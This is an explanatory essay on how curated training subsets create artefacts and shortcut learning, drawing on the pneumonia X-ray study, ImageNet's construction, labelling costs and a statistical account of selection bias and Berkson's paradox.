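# Training on curated subsets and the features that fail to generalise

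## The argument and the terms it needs

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the model, learns to make a judgement from examples that already carry the right answer, called the label. Labelling usually takes people time and money, so developers tend to train on a curated subset, meaning the part of the available or possible data that someone selected, cleaned, labelled or wrote for training. Researchers have long worried that curating a subset leaves patterns in it that predict the label there but not elsewhere, and that models learn these patterns. This concern has several names, including dataset bias, spurious correlation and shortcut learning.

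### An example: pneumonia on chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays. Their 158,323 X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Each X-ray was one example, labelled by whether the radiologist's written report pointed to pneumonia.

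A feature is any property of an input that a model can use to predict the label. On a chest film, that could be a cloudy patch in the lung, but also the overall brightness or the lettering in a corner. Training adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, about seven million in this case, until its predictions on the training films come close to the labels. Nobody specifies which features the network should use, so it ends up using whichever ones help with this.

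The Mount Sinai films came without labels, so the team labelled 405 reports by hand, trained a simple text model on them, and used it to label the rest. The labels for more than 42,000 films therefore depend on those 405 reports.

A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers set some examples aside. The team put 70% of patients at NIH and Mount Sinai in the training set, used 10% to decide when to stop training, and kept 20% for a final test. This is a held-out test because its examples come from the same subset the model trained on. The Indiana films served as an external test, which uses examples that other people gathered, at another place or by another method.

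The score was the AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random film with pneumonia above a random film without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai films together scored 0.931 on the held-out test and 0.815 on films from Indiana. A rule that ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the same held-out films, because the pneumonia rate was 34.2% in Mount Sinai's films and 1.2% in NIH's.

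### Four premises and a conclusion

The general argument behind cases like this one runs as follows.

1. Developers label only part of the data.
2. The way they choose, clean or write that part leaves artefacts in it: features that predict the label there and not in the task the model is meant for.
3. Models that train on the part rely on those artefacts.
4. Held-out tests do not show this, because the held-out examples carry the same artefacts.

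Accuracy on a held-out test therefore overstates accuracy on the target task, which is the judgement the model is meant to make on the cases it will be used on.

The first premise is the least disputed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that even for today's general-purpose systems, data curation and some kinds of fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) require a lot of human labelling. For the second, the computer scientist Aleksander Madry gave two examples in Communications of the ACM. ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, came from a photo-sharing site, and its pictures of crabs often show them on dinner plates. Images of tuberculosis often come from poorer countries with older machines, and models learn to associate the machine's digital signature with the disease.

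The third premise needs its own evidence because it is a claim about how learning algorithms behave. It can fail even where the second holds, since a model might ignore an artefact and learn the disease. For the fourth premise, *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* describes how developers in radiology often test models on films from the same population sample as the training films, and so overlook poor performance elsewhere.

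The conclusion is only a tendency. Zech and colleagues made five comparisons between scores on held-out and external films, and the external score was significantly lower in three. They also point out that an external score can be higher, for instance when a doctor has hand-picked clear cases for the external set.

### What counts as an artefact

An artefact is a feature that predicts the label in the curated subset because of how the subset was made, but does not predict it in the target task. If Y is the label and A is the feature, P(Y | A) differs from P(Y) in the subset but is equal or nearly equal to it in the target task. A core feature is one that predicts the label equally well in the subset and the target task. A shortcut is a decision rule that a model learns by relying on an artefact.

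Zech and colleagues ran an experiment that isolates the effect of how a subset is sampled. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. Each group had 5% pneumonia overall, and only the split of sick patients between the hospitals varied. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, the network scored 0.739 on held-out films and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the held-out score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score was 0.641. The Indiana scores are rough because only 39 films there were positive. Since the disease and the hospitals stayed the same, the sampling alone made the look of a hospital's films a strong predictor of pneumonia.

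Definitions of a spurious correlation vary in the literature. In statistics, it is a correlation that is not causal. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 65 papers and found very few that used the term that way. Researchers called a correlation spurious if it was irrelevant to the task, if it failed on new data, if a human would not have used it, or if it did harm. A correlation can meet one of these definitions but not another. For example, the tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so the correlation between them is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable, and moonlight would predict the tide quite well. Moonlight is not an artefact by the definition above, which depends on whether the prediction still holds on the target task. Whether a feature is an artefact therefore depends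 on what the model is for.

### Faults that resemble artefacts

Learning a feature that fails to generalise is closely related to overfitting, but the two are different. A model overfits when it memorises individual training examples, and a held-out test exposes this because memorised answers don't help on new examples. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show the difference with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures laid out the same way, so it had not overfitted. When the shapes could appear in other places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify them by position. At least three rules would have passed the held-out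 test (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and nothing in the data favoured the intended one.

Label noise, meaning wrong labels, is common. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) cites a 2021 finding that the test sets of standard benchmarks contain more than 3% errors on average. Random errors make the task harder to learn but give a model no pattern to exploit, whereas systematic errors can become an artefact. For example, the Mount Sinai text model counted a film as positive if the radiologist merely raised pneumonia as a possibility. This standard was looser than at the other sites, and Zech and colleagues think it may partly explain why the hospital predicted the label so well.

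Leakage occurs when a model trains on information that will not be available when it makes real predictions, or when training and test examples improperly overlap. The NIH collection has 112,120 films from 30,805 patients. The team split it by patient, because splitting by film could have put the same person's films in both the training and test sets, and the network could then have scored well by recognising patients. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. When they corrected the errors in studies that predict civil war, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. This sort of leakage is a mistake in procedure, and an auditor can find it by checking the procedure, but a subset that passes every such check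 can still be full of artefacts.

Distribution shift is the broadest of these terms and covers any difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. For example, patients may be older or pneumonia rarer, while the signs of the disease stay the same. Such changes can make a model less accurate even if it has learned no shortcut. Artefacts produce one kind of shift, in which a feature that was correlated with the label in training no longer is in use.

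A group is under-represented when a dataset has too few examples of it. If a collection has few films of children, a network may do badly on children because it has had too little training on them, even with no false clue involved. Under-representation and false clues occur together when the scarce group is the one that breaks a pattern, such as photographs of waterbirds on land. In *The Clever Hans Mirage*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) list group imbalance, selection bias and sampling noise (the chance patterns of a small sample) as sources of spurious correlations.

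### Snow, a metal token and a chest drain

In a much-repeated example, researchers deliberately trained a model to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They picked twenty training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, because they wanted to see whether people could spot a bad classifier. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, ten at first trusted it. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, a medical review, presents this as a classic example of a model gone astray, but the experiment shows only that a model will use an artefact if someone plants one. It didn't measure how often artefacts arise by accident.

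Snow in ordinary photographs is a harder case than snow in those twenty, because wolves may well appear in snow more often than dogs do, just as cows mostly stand on grass. Geirhos and colleagues note that many shortcuts start from natural relationships like these. Snow would then be a fair clue for sorting more photographs from the same source, but worthless for photographs taken where both animals walk through snow all winter. A model that relied on it would have learned an artefact of where its photographs came from.

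The hospital's marker is a small metal token that technicians place at the edge of the film to show left and right, and each hospital uses it in its own way. The heat maps that highlight the token came from a second network, which Zech and colleagues had trained to identify the hospital, although Bell and Wang, like others, retell the case as one where the pneumonia model was reading the token. The second network could also identify the hospital without the token. On a sample of NIH films, an average of about 36 of the 49 image regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* provides firmer evidence about markers. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative film, the models' predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker, and by more than when they swapped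 random patches of the same size.

The marker is certainly an artefact in Indiana. It is a legitimate clue for ranking all the patients at NIH and Mount Sinai in a single list, because the hospital does predict the disease there, but no doctor works from such a list. Within Mount Sinai, the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.805, against 0.802 for one trained on Mount Sinai alone. Within NIH, it scored 0.733, against 0.750 for one trained on NIH alone, so pooling the films hardly helped at either hospital. The jump to 0.931 probably came from the network telling the hospitals apart, which is also the explanation Zech and colleagues favour.

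Using data from a single hospital does not necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different makers, and a network could classify the films by department without error. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The team noticed the difference in scanners only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand.

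The chest drain is the hardest test of the definition. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors treat it by inserting a tube, the chest drain, to let the air out. Many of the NIH films labelled as pneumothorax therefore show a tube, which is much easier to see than the thin edge of a collapsed lung. Doctors everywhere use these tubes, so a model that looked for them could do well at many hospitals and pass an external test. In an emergency department, however, it could miss the untreated patients, who are the ones who need it. The drain is a sound predictor for the population of films, but it is an artefact when the purpose is to find the disease before treatment. The artefact arises because the films were collected without regard to when in the patient's care they were taken. One could also call it leakage, since the tube is visible evidence that a doctor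 has already made the diagnosis.

One unresolved case is a model that was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside lesions that worry them. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern doubts that relying on the ruler would hurt in practice, since dermatologists will keep using rulers. That seems right for photographs dermatologists take, but not for ones patients take at home. Even in the clinic, a tool adds little if it only repeats the doctor's own suspicion.

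### Clever Hans and the tanks

The standard comparison is Clever Hans, a horse that drew crowds in Germany in the early twentieth century by appearing to do arithmetic, when he was responding to involuntary cues in his trainer's posture. Testing him on more sums of the same kind, with the same trainer present, would have seemed to confirm his ability every time, and held-out tests have the same problem. Geirhos and colleagues add the example of rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour, which rats can barely see. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability disappeared when the experimenters controlled for smell.

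In the usual version of a machine learning fable, the US Army wants a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 200 photographs, train the network on half, and find that it classifies the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then tests it on its own photographs, and it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

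The tank story contains every premise of the argument, which explains why lecturers have repeated it for so long, but it probably never happened. Gwern collected versions in print from 1992 onwards and found that almost every detail varies: the decade, the country, whether the tanks were real or plywood, whether the sunny photos were the ones with tanks or the ones without, and how anyone discovered the mistake. None of the versions can be traced to a report of the experiment. The 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, critics of artificial intelligence, already calls the story a "legend". In *Detecting Tanks*, jefftk found a promising candidate for the original study but had to drop it because the Dreyfus article was older.

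The tank story most likely began with a question from the audience. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in a 2013 email that some fifty years earlier he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks, and had suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. He did not claim that anyone checked. Laveen Kanal and a colleague did work on detecting tanks in aerial photographs in those years, and Kanal remembered it going well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their method also seems to have removed overall brightness before the images reached the network. Gwern guesses that Fredkin was asking about this project, and that secrecy kept the researchers from answering as people came to repeat his question as fact. That fits these accounts, but no record places Fredkin at a talk about the project.

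Gwern goes further and argues that the fable exaggerates a real but modest problem. Developers now routinely vary the brightness of training images and start from networks trained on millions of varied pictures, and if biased datasets often made deployed systems useless, people would have real disasters to cite. The point about brightness is good, but "useless" sets the bar too high. The pneumonia network was far from useless in Indiana, though it performed much worse there than on its held-out test data.

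Something very like the tank story did happen to Thomas Dietterich, who has described it himself. His project photographed 54 classes of insect in vials of alcohol. Student workers photographed the vials one box at a time, and so one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the image regions it relied on showed that it was using the bubbles, not the insects.

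## Why developers label only part of the data

Developers use curated subsets mainly to save labour. Photographing insects one box at a time, for example, is a sensible way to do this. ImageNet took a lot of work to label, even though each label needed only a glance.

### Building ImageNet

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes an image dataset that takes its categories from WordNet, a database of English words. WordNet groups synonyms under one meaning and arranges the meanings in a tree, so "husky" falls under "working dog", which falls under "dog". It has about 80,000 noun meanings, and the team aimed to collect 500 to 1,000 clean pictures each for most of them.

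They began by sending each category's synonyms to several image search engines to collect candidate pictures. An engine returns at most about a thousand pictures per query, so they added words from the parent category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had more than 10,000 candidates per category on average, most of them wrong. For mammals, Fei-Fei Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, put the share of correct pictures at 26%, ranging from 80% for the bottlenose dolphin to 1% for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar.

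People then had to check the pictures. To estimate how long this would take, Li assumed 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate pictures each, three people checking every picture, and a speed of two pictures a second. That comes to 600 million seconds, or about 19 years for one person working without a break. Li (2013) later estimated, in the slides for *Large-Scale Visual Recognition Powered by Big Data and Big Crowd*, that graduate students would have needed 20 years and more than $2 million. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, recall that the project first tried undergraduates and then considered having algorithms do part of the work. They objected that a dataset made by machines could only be as good as the best algorithms of the time.

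In the summer of 2008 the team found Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can pay strangers to do small tasks. Each worker saw a category's definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate pictures, and clicked on the pictures that showed the object. As *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out, workers could only confirm or reject the proposed label, not choose an alternative such as a similar breed.

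Workers made mistakes and disagreed, so several people voted on each picture. At least ten people voted on each picture in a first sample from every category, and an algorithm used their votes to work out how far to trust a tally. Two votes in favour and none against made a picture 97% likely to be a cat but only 83% likely to be a Burmese cat. Workers then voted on each remaining picture until the tally reached a set level of confidence, and the team kept the picture only if a convincing majority had said yes. In some categories no picture won a majority, which Deng and colleagues took as a sign that those categories were hard to illustrate with pictures.

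ImageNet grew from no pictures in July 2008 to 3 million that December and 11 million by April 2010. According to Li's 2013 slides, more than 50,000 workers looked at over 160 million images and made over 550 million yes-or-no decisions. The project kept about 14 million pictures, or roughly one in eleven. When an independent group checked 80 categories, an average of 99.7% of the pictures were labelled correctly. But Flickr alone held more than 3 billion photographs at the time, so even an effort of this size covered only a tiny part of what was available.

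Most researchers then used an even smaller part. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the subset of 1,000 categories and 1,281,167 training pictures used in an annual competition. The organisers first drew categories at random and filtered out the obscure ones by hand. They later dropped others, such as "New Zealand beach", because it was hard to mark where the object was in the picture.

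### What a label costs

ImageNet's labels were about as cheap as human labels get. Georgia Tech course slides list a 2008 price of $5,000 for 100,000 annotations on Mechanical Turk, or five cents each. They also show a yes-or-no question ("Is this a dog?") that paid one cent.

Recent crowd prices are somewhat higher. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), labels for hate speech in TikTok comments cost 8.3 cents each, at a wage of £9 an hour. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), it cost £0.41 per example to have three people mark which aspects of something a text praises or criticises.

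Quality control can more than double the cost of labelling. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports a study in which people judged whether "they" meant one person or several. Crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to pay all of them and used answers from only some, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost less, at $68.75 per 100 usable examples.

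The shortage of specialists matters as much as their price. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* notes that large-scale expert annotation is costly and hard to expand because few experts are available. Crowd workers often can't replace them. If a radiologist needed one minute for each of the 224,316 chest X-rays in one well-known collection, reading the whole set once would take about 3,700 hours, or roughly two working years. If five radiologists each read the whole set, they would need about ten working years in total. Experts who write model answers for language models work more slowly still, because they have to compose text rather than pick a label, so a budget that pays for many thousands of crowd labels buys far fewer expert answers.

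### Taking labels from existing reports

In medicine, developers can often get around the shortage of labels by using what doctors have already written down. *CheXpert* (2019) introduced a collection of 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients and a program that labelled the images using the radiologists' reports.

*Image Embedding and Model Ensembling for Automated Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2021) describes the three steps of CheXpert's labelling program. The program first searched the "Impression" section of each report, which summarises the main findings, for phrases that radiologists had listed in advance. It then marked each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. Finally, it turned the marks into a row of 14 entries for each image, one per finding, with 1 for positive, 0 for negative and u for uncertain. The text model that produced the Mount Sinai labels also used reports, but it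 learned from examples instead of following lists of phrases.

The method is cheap because a hospital has already paid for the expert's time. However, the labels record what a radiologist chose to put in a summary, which may differ from what the film shows. If a radiologist left an old, harmless finding out of the summary, the program had nothing to match.

The uncertain entries are a further problem, and *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) describes several ways to handle them. The simplest is to discard every record with an uncertain finding. Another is to train a model on the remaining records and use it to fill in the missing labels. The CheXpert team found that different methods worked best for different diseases. To compare the methods, they still needed reliable labels, so three radiologists labelled 200 studies by hand, and five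 others agreed on labels for another 500, which were used for the final test.

### Does training on the web remove the bottleneck?

One objection to the first premise is that much of modern AI no longer depends on labels. In self-supervised learning, the answers come from the training data. For example, a language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and the right answer is the word that comes next. Developers can train on trillions of words this way without paying anyone to label them.

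The first stage of training a language model doesn't need labels, so labelling now happens in later stages. A model that only predicts the next word will continue a text, and developers usually have to fine-tune it on example answers that people have written or chosen before it becomes a useful assistant. These sets can be tiny compared with the web (LIMA, a well-known one from 2023, had 1,000 examples). Developers also use preference data, for which people compare two answers and say which is better. To train detectors for things like hate speech or dangerous requests, they need labelled examples of both what to flag and what to leave alone. They also need trustworthy answers for tests.

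A stronger objection is that language models can now do the labelling. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, people labelled 3,800 training comments for $316, while GPT-5.2 labelled the entire pool of 25,974 comments for $28. At that price, developers don't need to choose a subset to label. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) concludes that manual annotation would have been less efficient on all of its tasks and only marginally more accurate on some.

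The savings depend heavily on the model. The same study estimated that finding the dictionary form of every word in a 100-million-token collection could cost from $500 to $28 million. The sentiment study estimated that a leading commercial model cost about $0.36 per example, not much less than its crowd workers.

These results weaken the premise for fairly simple text tasks, but human labels are still needed to check the machine's work. The TikTok study set aside 1,200 comments for evaluation, and *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) measured its models against labels from highly qualified people. A model that labels everything also repeats its mistakes throughout the data, and consistent mistakes can become artefacts.

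Even when labels are free, developers may still train on a subset because a well-chosen part of the data can produce a better model than the whole.

### Where subsets come from

Whatever the reason for using a subset, its contents depend on how someone chose it. Most datasets combine several methods.

The most common method is to use whatever data is at hand. MIT's lecture notes *Dataset Creation and Curation* call this availability bias. They also list related problems, such as data from only one country or period, too few people from a minority group, and rare events missing from the data. About a fifth of ImageNet's early categories had very few images, in some cases because there were few on the web (one example was the vespertilian bat). This method leaves out whatever people don't photograph or upload and, in medicine, patients who never reach the hospital.

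When developers keep only the examples that are easy to label or that labellers agree on, they remove doubtful cases. ImageNet's voting had this effect, as does dropping every X-ray with an uncertain finding. ImageNet's workers were instructed to accept partly hidden objects, but a half-hidden animal is still more likely to split the vote. A model trained on the remaining pictures has few borderline cases to learn from, although such cases may be common in use.

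Sometimes there is no suitable data to collect, so developers pay people to write examples. A worker might receive a sentence and have to write another that contradicts it. This lets the developer control the topics and the balance of labels. But the data will lack anything the writers don't think of, and someone who writes dozens of contradictions in a day probably falls back on habit.

Developers also combine datasets from different sources, often to save money. For one contest, the ImageNet team needed to know which of 200 kinds of object appeared in each of about 400,000 pictures. Asking about every object in every picture would have taken 80 million answers. Russakovsky and colleagues designed a quicker way of asking and, because of the budget, accepted pictures from several sources. In the training set, 63% came from an earlier contest and 24% were pictures that workers had rejected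 while building ImageNet, which now served as examples without the object. The test set had a different mixture, with 77% from the earlier contest, excluding pictures in which the object filled more than half the frame, and 23% new scenes from Flickr.

A joined dataset can be large and varied and still lack certain combinations. The pneumonia data included many sick patients and many NIH patients, but few sick NIH patients.

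When a collection is too big for people to look through, a program can score each example for quality and keep the best. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* using DataComp, a public list of 12.8 million web images with captions. They could retrieve only 8.77 million because the other links had died. They used CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption fits a picture, to select the best-matching 30%. A new model trained on that part averaged 0.147 over 38 tasks, compared with 0.134 for one trained on everything and 0.125 for one trained on a random half. However, a scorer may discard good examples that it scores inaccurately, such as an accurate caption in a language that was rare in its training data.

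### Agents that choose the data

Kang and colleagues mainly asked whether coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own, could take over choosing the training examples. They used a pool of 665,298 examples, mostly questions and answers about images, which earlier researchers had combined from six sources. An agent could pick 10,000 of them, or 1.5%. A fixed procedure then trained a model on those examples and scored it on eight benchmarks, and the agent used the scores to revise its choice. A session usually lasted ten rounds.

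The model scored 28.8 before this training and 37.1 after training on the whole pool, a gain of 8.3 points. Training on 10,000 random examples recovered 37% of that gain on average. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recovered 59% when it had only the task and the tools, mostly by adjusting how many examples to take from each source. When the researchers required it to adapt a published method in every round, the average rose to 63%, and the best session scored 34.9, or about 73% of the gain. In that session, the agent chose examples on which the model made large errors, then dropped the most extreme ones as probable mistakes in the data.

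In a further experiment, the agent could use another model to rewrite the examples it picked. After 20 rounds, 10,000 rewritten examples recovered 71% of the gain. That figure reflects both selection and rewriting.

A random 100,000 examples recovered 59%, so choosing examples well had roughly the same effect as using ten times as much data. But it didn't save any labelling, because every example in the pool was already labelled. *A Survey of Dataset Refinement for Problems in Computer Vision Datasets* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this kind of subset selection, which reduces the compute needed for training, from active learning, which picks unlabelled examples for people to label.

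The percentages may also be somewhat inflated. Each session's result was the score from its best round, measured on the same eight benchmarks whose scores the agent saw throughout. An automatic check blocked datasets that overlapped heavily with the test questions, but it could not stop the agent from tuning its choice to those tests. Kang and colleagues warn that datasets curated this way may amplify biases, lose under-represented examples or fit a narrow set of benchmarks, and they recommend that people or programs review such datasets before anyone relies on them.

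## How selection creates correlations the task does not have

Search engines, crowd votes and scoring programs all select some examples for the subset and leave out the rest. Statisticians describe any such choice with a selection variable, S, which is 1 for an example that enters the subset and 0 for one that does not. In the notation of *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008), a model trains on examples from Pr[z | s=1] instead of Pr[z], where z is an input together with its label. Econometricians already knew this problem as sample selection bias when Zadrozny put it in machine-learning terms in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*.

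### What Bayes' rule gives

Let y be the label and a an attribute of the input, such as a grassy background. In the target task, the chance of label y among inputs with attribute a is P(y | a). In the subset it is P(y | a, S=1), and Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(y | a, S=1) = P(y | a) × P(S=1 | y, a) / P(S=1 | a)

The fraction divides the selection rate for examples with both the label and the attribute by the selection rate for all examples with the attribute. If the two rates are equal, the subset accurately reflects how the attribute relates to the label. If examples with both are selected at a higher rate than other examples with the attribute, the subset overstates the connection.

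When there are only two labels, it is easier to work with odds, meaning the chance of a positive label divided by the chance of a negative one. The bottom of the fraction then cancels:

odds of y=1 given a, in the subset = odds of y=1 given a, in the task × P(S=1 | y=1, a) / P(S=1 | y=0, a)

The effect of selection depends only on how much more likely positives are than negatives to be selected, measured separately for inputs with and without the attribute.

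### A worked example

Take 4,000 examples. Half have a positive label and half have the attribute, and the two are unrelated, so each of the four combinations has 1,000 examples. Someone now keeps positives with probability 0.9 if the attribute is present and 0.1 if it is absent, and keeps negatives with probability 0.5 either way. On average, the subset looks like this:

| | Attribute present | Attribute absent | Total |
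|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Negative | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Share positive | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

In the full 4,000, the share of positives is 0.5 with or without the attribute, so the attribute does not help predict the label. In the subset, the share is 0.64 with the attribute and 0.17 without it. The odds formula gives the same result, with odds of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 when the attribute is present and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 when it is absent.

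A rule that uses only the attribute, predicting positive when it is present and negative when it is absent, correctly labels 900 positives and 500 negatives out of 2,000 examples, an accuracy of 70%. On the target task, its accuracy is 50%.

Developers commonly check that their labels are balanced, but that check would not reveal the problem here. The subset has 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, the same balance as the population, because the high selection rate for positives with the attribute offsets the low rate for positives without it. Counting the attribute would show that it appears in 70% of the subset but only 50% of the population. However, the attribute can be balanced too. If negatives enter with probability 0.1 when the attribute is present and 0.9 when it is absent, the subset has 1,000 examples of each label, 1,000 with the attribute and 1,000 without, and the rule scores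 90%. Only counting each combination of label and attribute would then reveal the problem, and that requires someone to have thought of the attribute and recorded it for every example.

This kind of selection can happen unintentionally. Suppose the label is "cow" and the attribute is grass. People voting on pictures would probably recognise a half-hidden cow in a meadow but hesitate over the same shape on a beach. Grass would not affect whether pictures of other things were included. MIT's lecture notes show two photographs of cows, one that a classifier recognised and one that it missed, and suggest that the training pictures always showed cows in grass fields. Here, selection probably only strengthened the natural link between cows and grass.

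### Berkson's paradox

Selection can also create a correlation between two unrelated things. The standard account comes from Joseph Berkson, a medical statistician, who argued in 1946 that diseases can appear related among hospital patients even when they are unrelated in the population. *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge* traces the effect to differing rates of admission, since a person with two diseases has two reasons to be in hospital.

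Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, 10% have diabetes and 10% have an inflamed gallbladder, independently of each other. Then 100 people have both, 900 have only diabetes, 900 have only the gallbladder disease and 8,100 have neither. Each disease independently puts half of the people who have it in hospital, so three-quarters of those with both are there, along with 2% of those with neither, who come for other reasons. The hospital then has 75 patients with both diseases, 450 with only diabetes, 450 with only the gallbladder disease and 162 with neither. Of its patients, 14% of those with diabetes and 74% of those without it have an inflamed gallbladder, compared with 10% of both groups in the town. The difference arises because a diabetic patient already has a reason to be in hospital, while a patient without diabetes must have another reason, which is often an inflamed gallbladder.

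Hospital admission is a collider, which *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* defines as a variable that two other variables both cause. Looking only at cases where a collider has a particular value can make its causes appear related. S is a collider whenever the label and an attribute both affect selection. The direction of the false link depends on the selection rates. It is negative in the hospital example, because either disease is enough for admission, and positive in the worked example, because positive examples with the attribute are the most likely to be selected.

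The paradox has misled people. In the 1950s a well-known professor, Henschen, claimed from autopsies that people with hardened arteries were less likely to have cancer. *Observations by a statistical watchdog* describes how its author and the physician Willem van der Linden answered him with a small numerical example. They showed that different risks of death alone could produce the pattern, even if the two diseases were unrelated among the living, so autopsies could not settle whether the diseases were related.

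Medical image archives have a similar weakness, because they include a healthy shoulder only if a doctor had a reason to scan it. *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias* examines this for tears of the rotator cuff, the tendons around the shoulder, by comparing healthy controls who had scans with controls chosen whether or not they had been scanned. If a condition such as diabetes makes a scan more likely, it will be too common among the scanned controls, and any real link between the condition and tears will look weaker than it is.

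*Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (2022) points out that selecting on a consequence of a collider induces the same kind of association as selecting on the collider itself. For example, a person's birthplace and gender might both affect how prominent they become, and prominence affects whether anyone writes about them. Birthplace and gender would then be correlated in a collection of biographies even if they were unrelated at birth. *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) argues that language models can learn false dependences from their training text in this way.

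### Which kinds of selection do harm

*Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* (Chung and Lin, 2023) shows how selection affects an odds ratio, which is the odds of an outcome when an attribute is present divided by the odds when it is absent. A ratio of 1 means the two are not connected. The ratio stays unbiased if selection depends only on the attribute or only on the outcome, though selecting on the outcome changes how common it appears to be. If selection depends on both, the ratio is biased.

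Epidemiologists rely on this in case-control studies, which deliberately include far more sick people than a random sample would. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* explains that such a study works only if the attribute being studied does not also affect who gets in. A developer who keeps every rare positive and a random tenth of the negatives meets the same condition. A model trained on that subset will predict positives too often, but the selection has not made any feature falsely predictive.

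The damage from a selection rule can be summarised in a single number. Bokern, Rentsch and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies*, use the selection odds ratio, which combines the four rates of selection:

selection odds ratio = (rate with both × rate with neither) / (rate with outcome only × rate with attribute only)

The odds ratio in the subset is the true one multiplied by this number. For the worked example it is (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5), or 9, so an odds ratio of 1 in the task becomes 9 in the subset. (Work on coresets, small subsets that an algorithm picks to replace a larger training set, uses a related summary called the bias level, which *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) defines as the strongest dependence between any class and any spurious feature.)

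The formula also shows that selection can depend on both label and attribute and still barely change the odds ratio. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* gives an invented example of 2,000 patients. Survivors have a 20% chance of entering the database if they are outside hospital and a 40% chance if they are in hospital. For patients who die, the chances are 40% and 70%. Although these rates differ widely, selection only moves the odds ratio from 0.375 to 0.33. Being in hospital doubles a survivor's chance of entering and nearly doubles it for those who die, so the effects on the odds ratio almost cancel. They would cancel exactly if the last rate were 80%. A false correlation therefore arises when selection favours particular combinations of label and attribute beyond the separate effects of each.

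When filters are applied in sequence, their selection odds ratios multiply, so several mild preferences can combine into a strong one. Three filters with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 8.

Selection effects in real data can be small. Chung and Lin used a survey of 15,247 adults in Taiwan, 88% of whom agreed to let researchers link their answers to insurance records. The odds ratio between smoking and having had a recent bowel examination was 0.69 among all the adults and 0.76 among those who agreed. But ImageNet kept only about one candidate picture in eleven, so a preference in its selection could change correlations much more.

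Usually nobody knows the selection rates. Bokern and colleagues studied whether a type of inhaler affected deaths from severe COVID-19, but they had no record of patients who were severely ill and recovered at home. They tried four assumptions about the death rate among people who never reached hospital, and the corrected odds ratio ranged from 0.81 to 1.28. The inhaler looked protective under some assumptions and harmful under others, although every estimate was also consistent with no effect.

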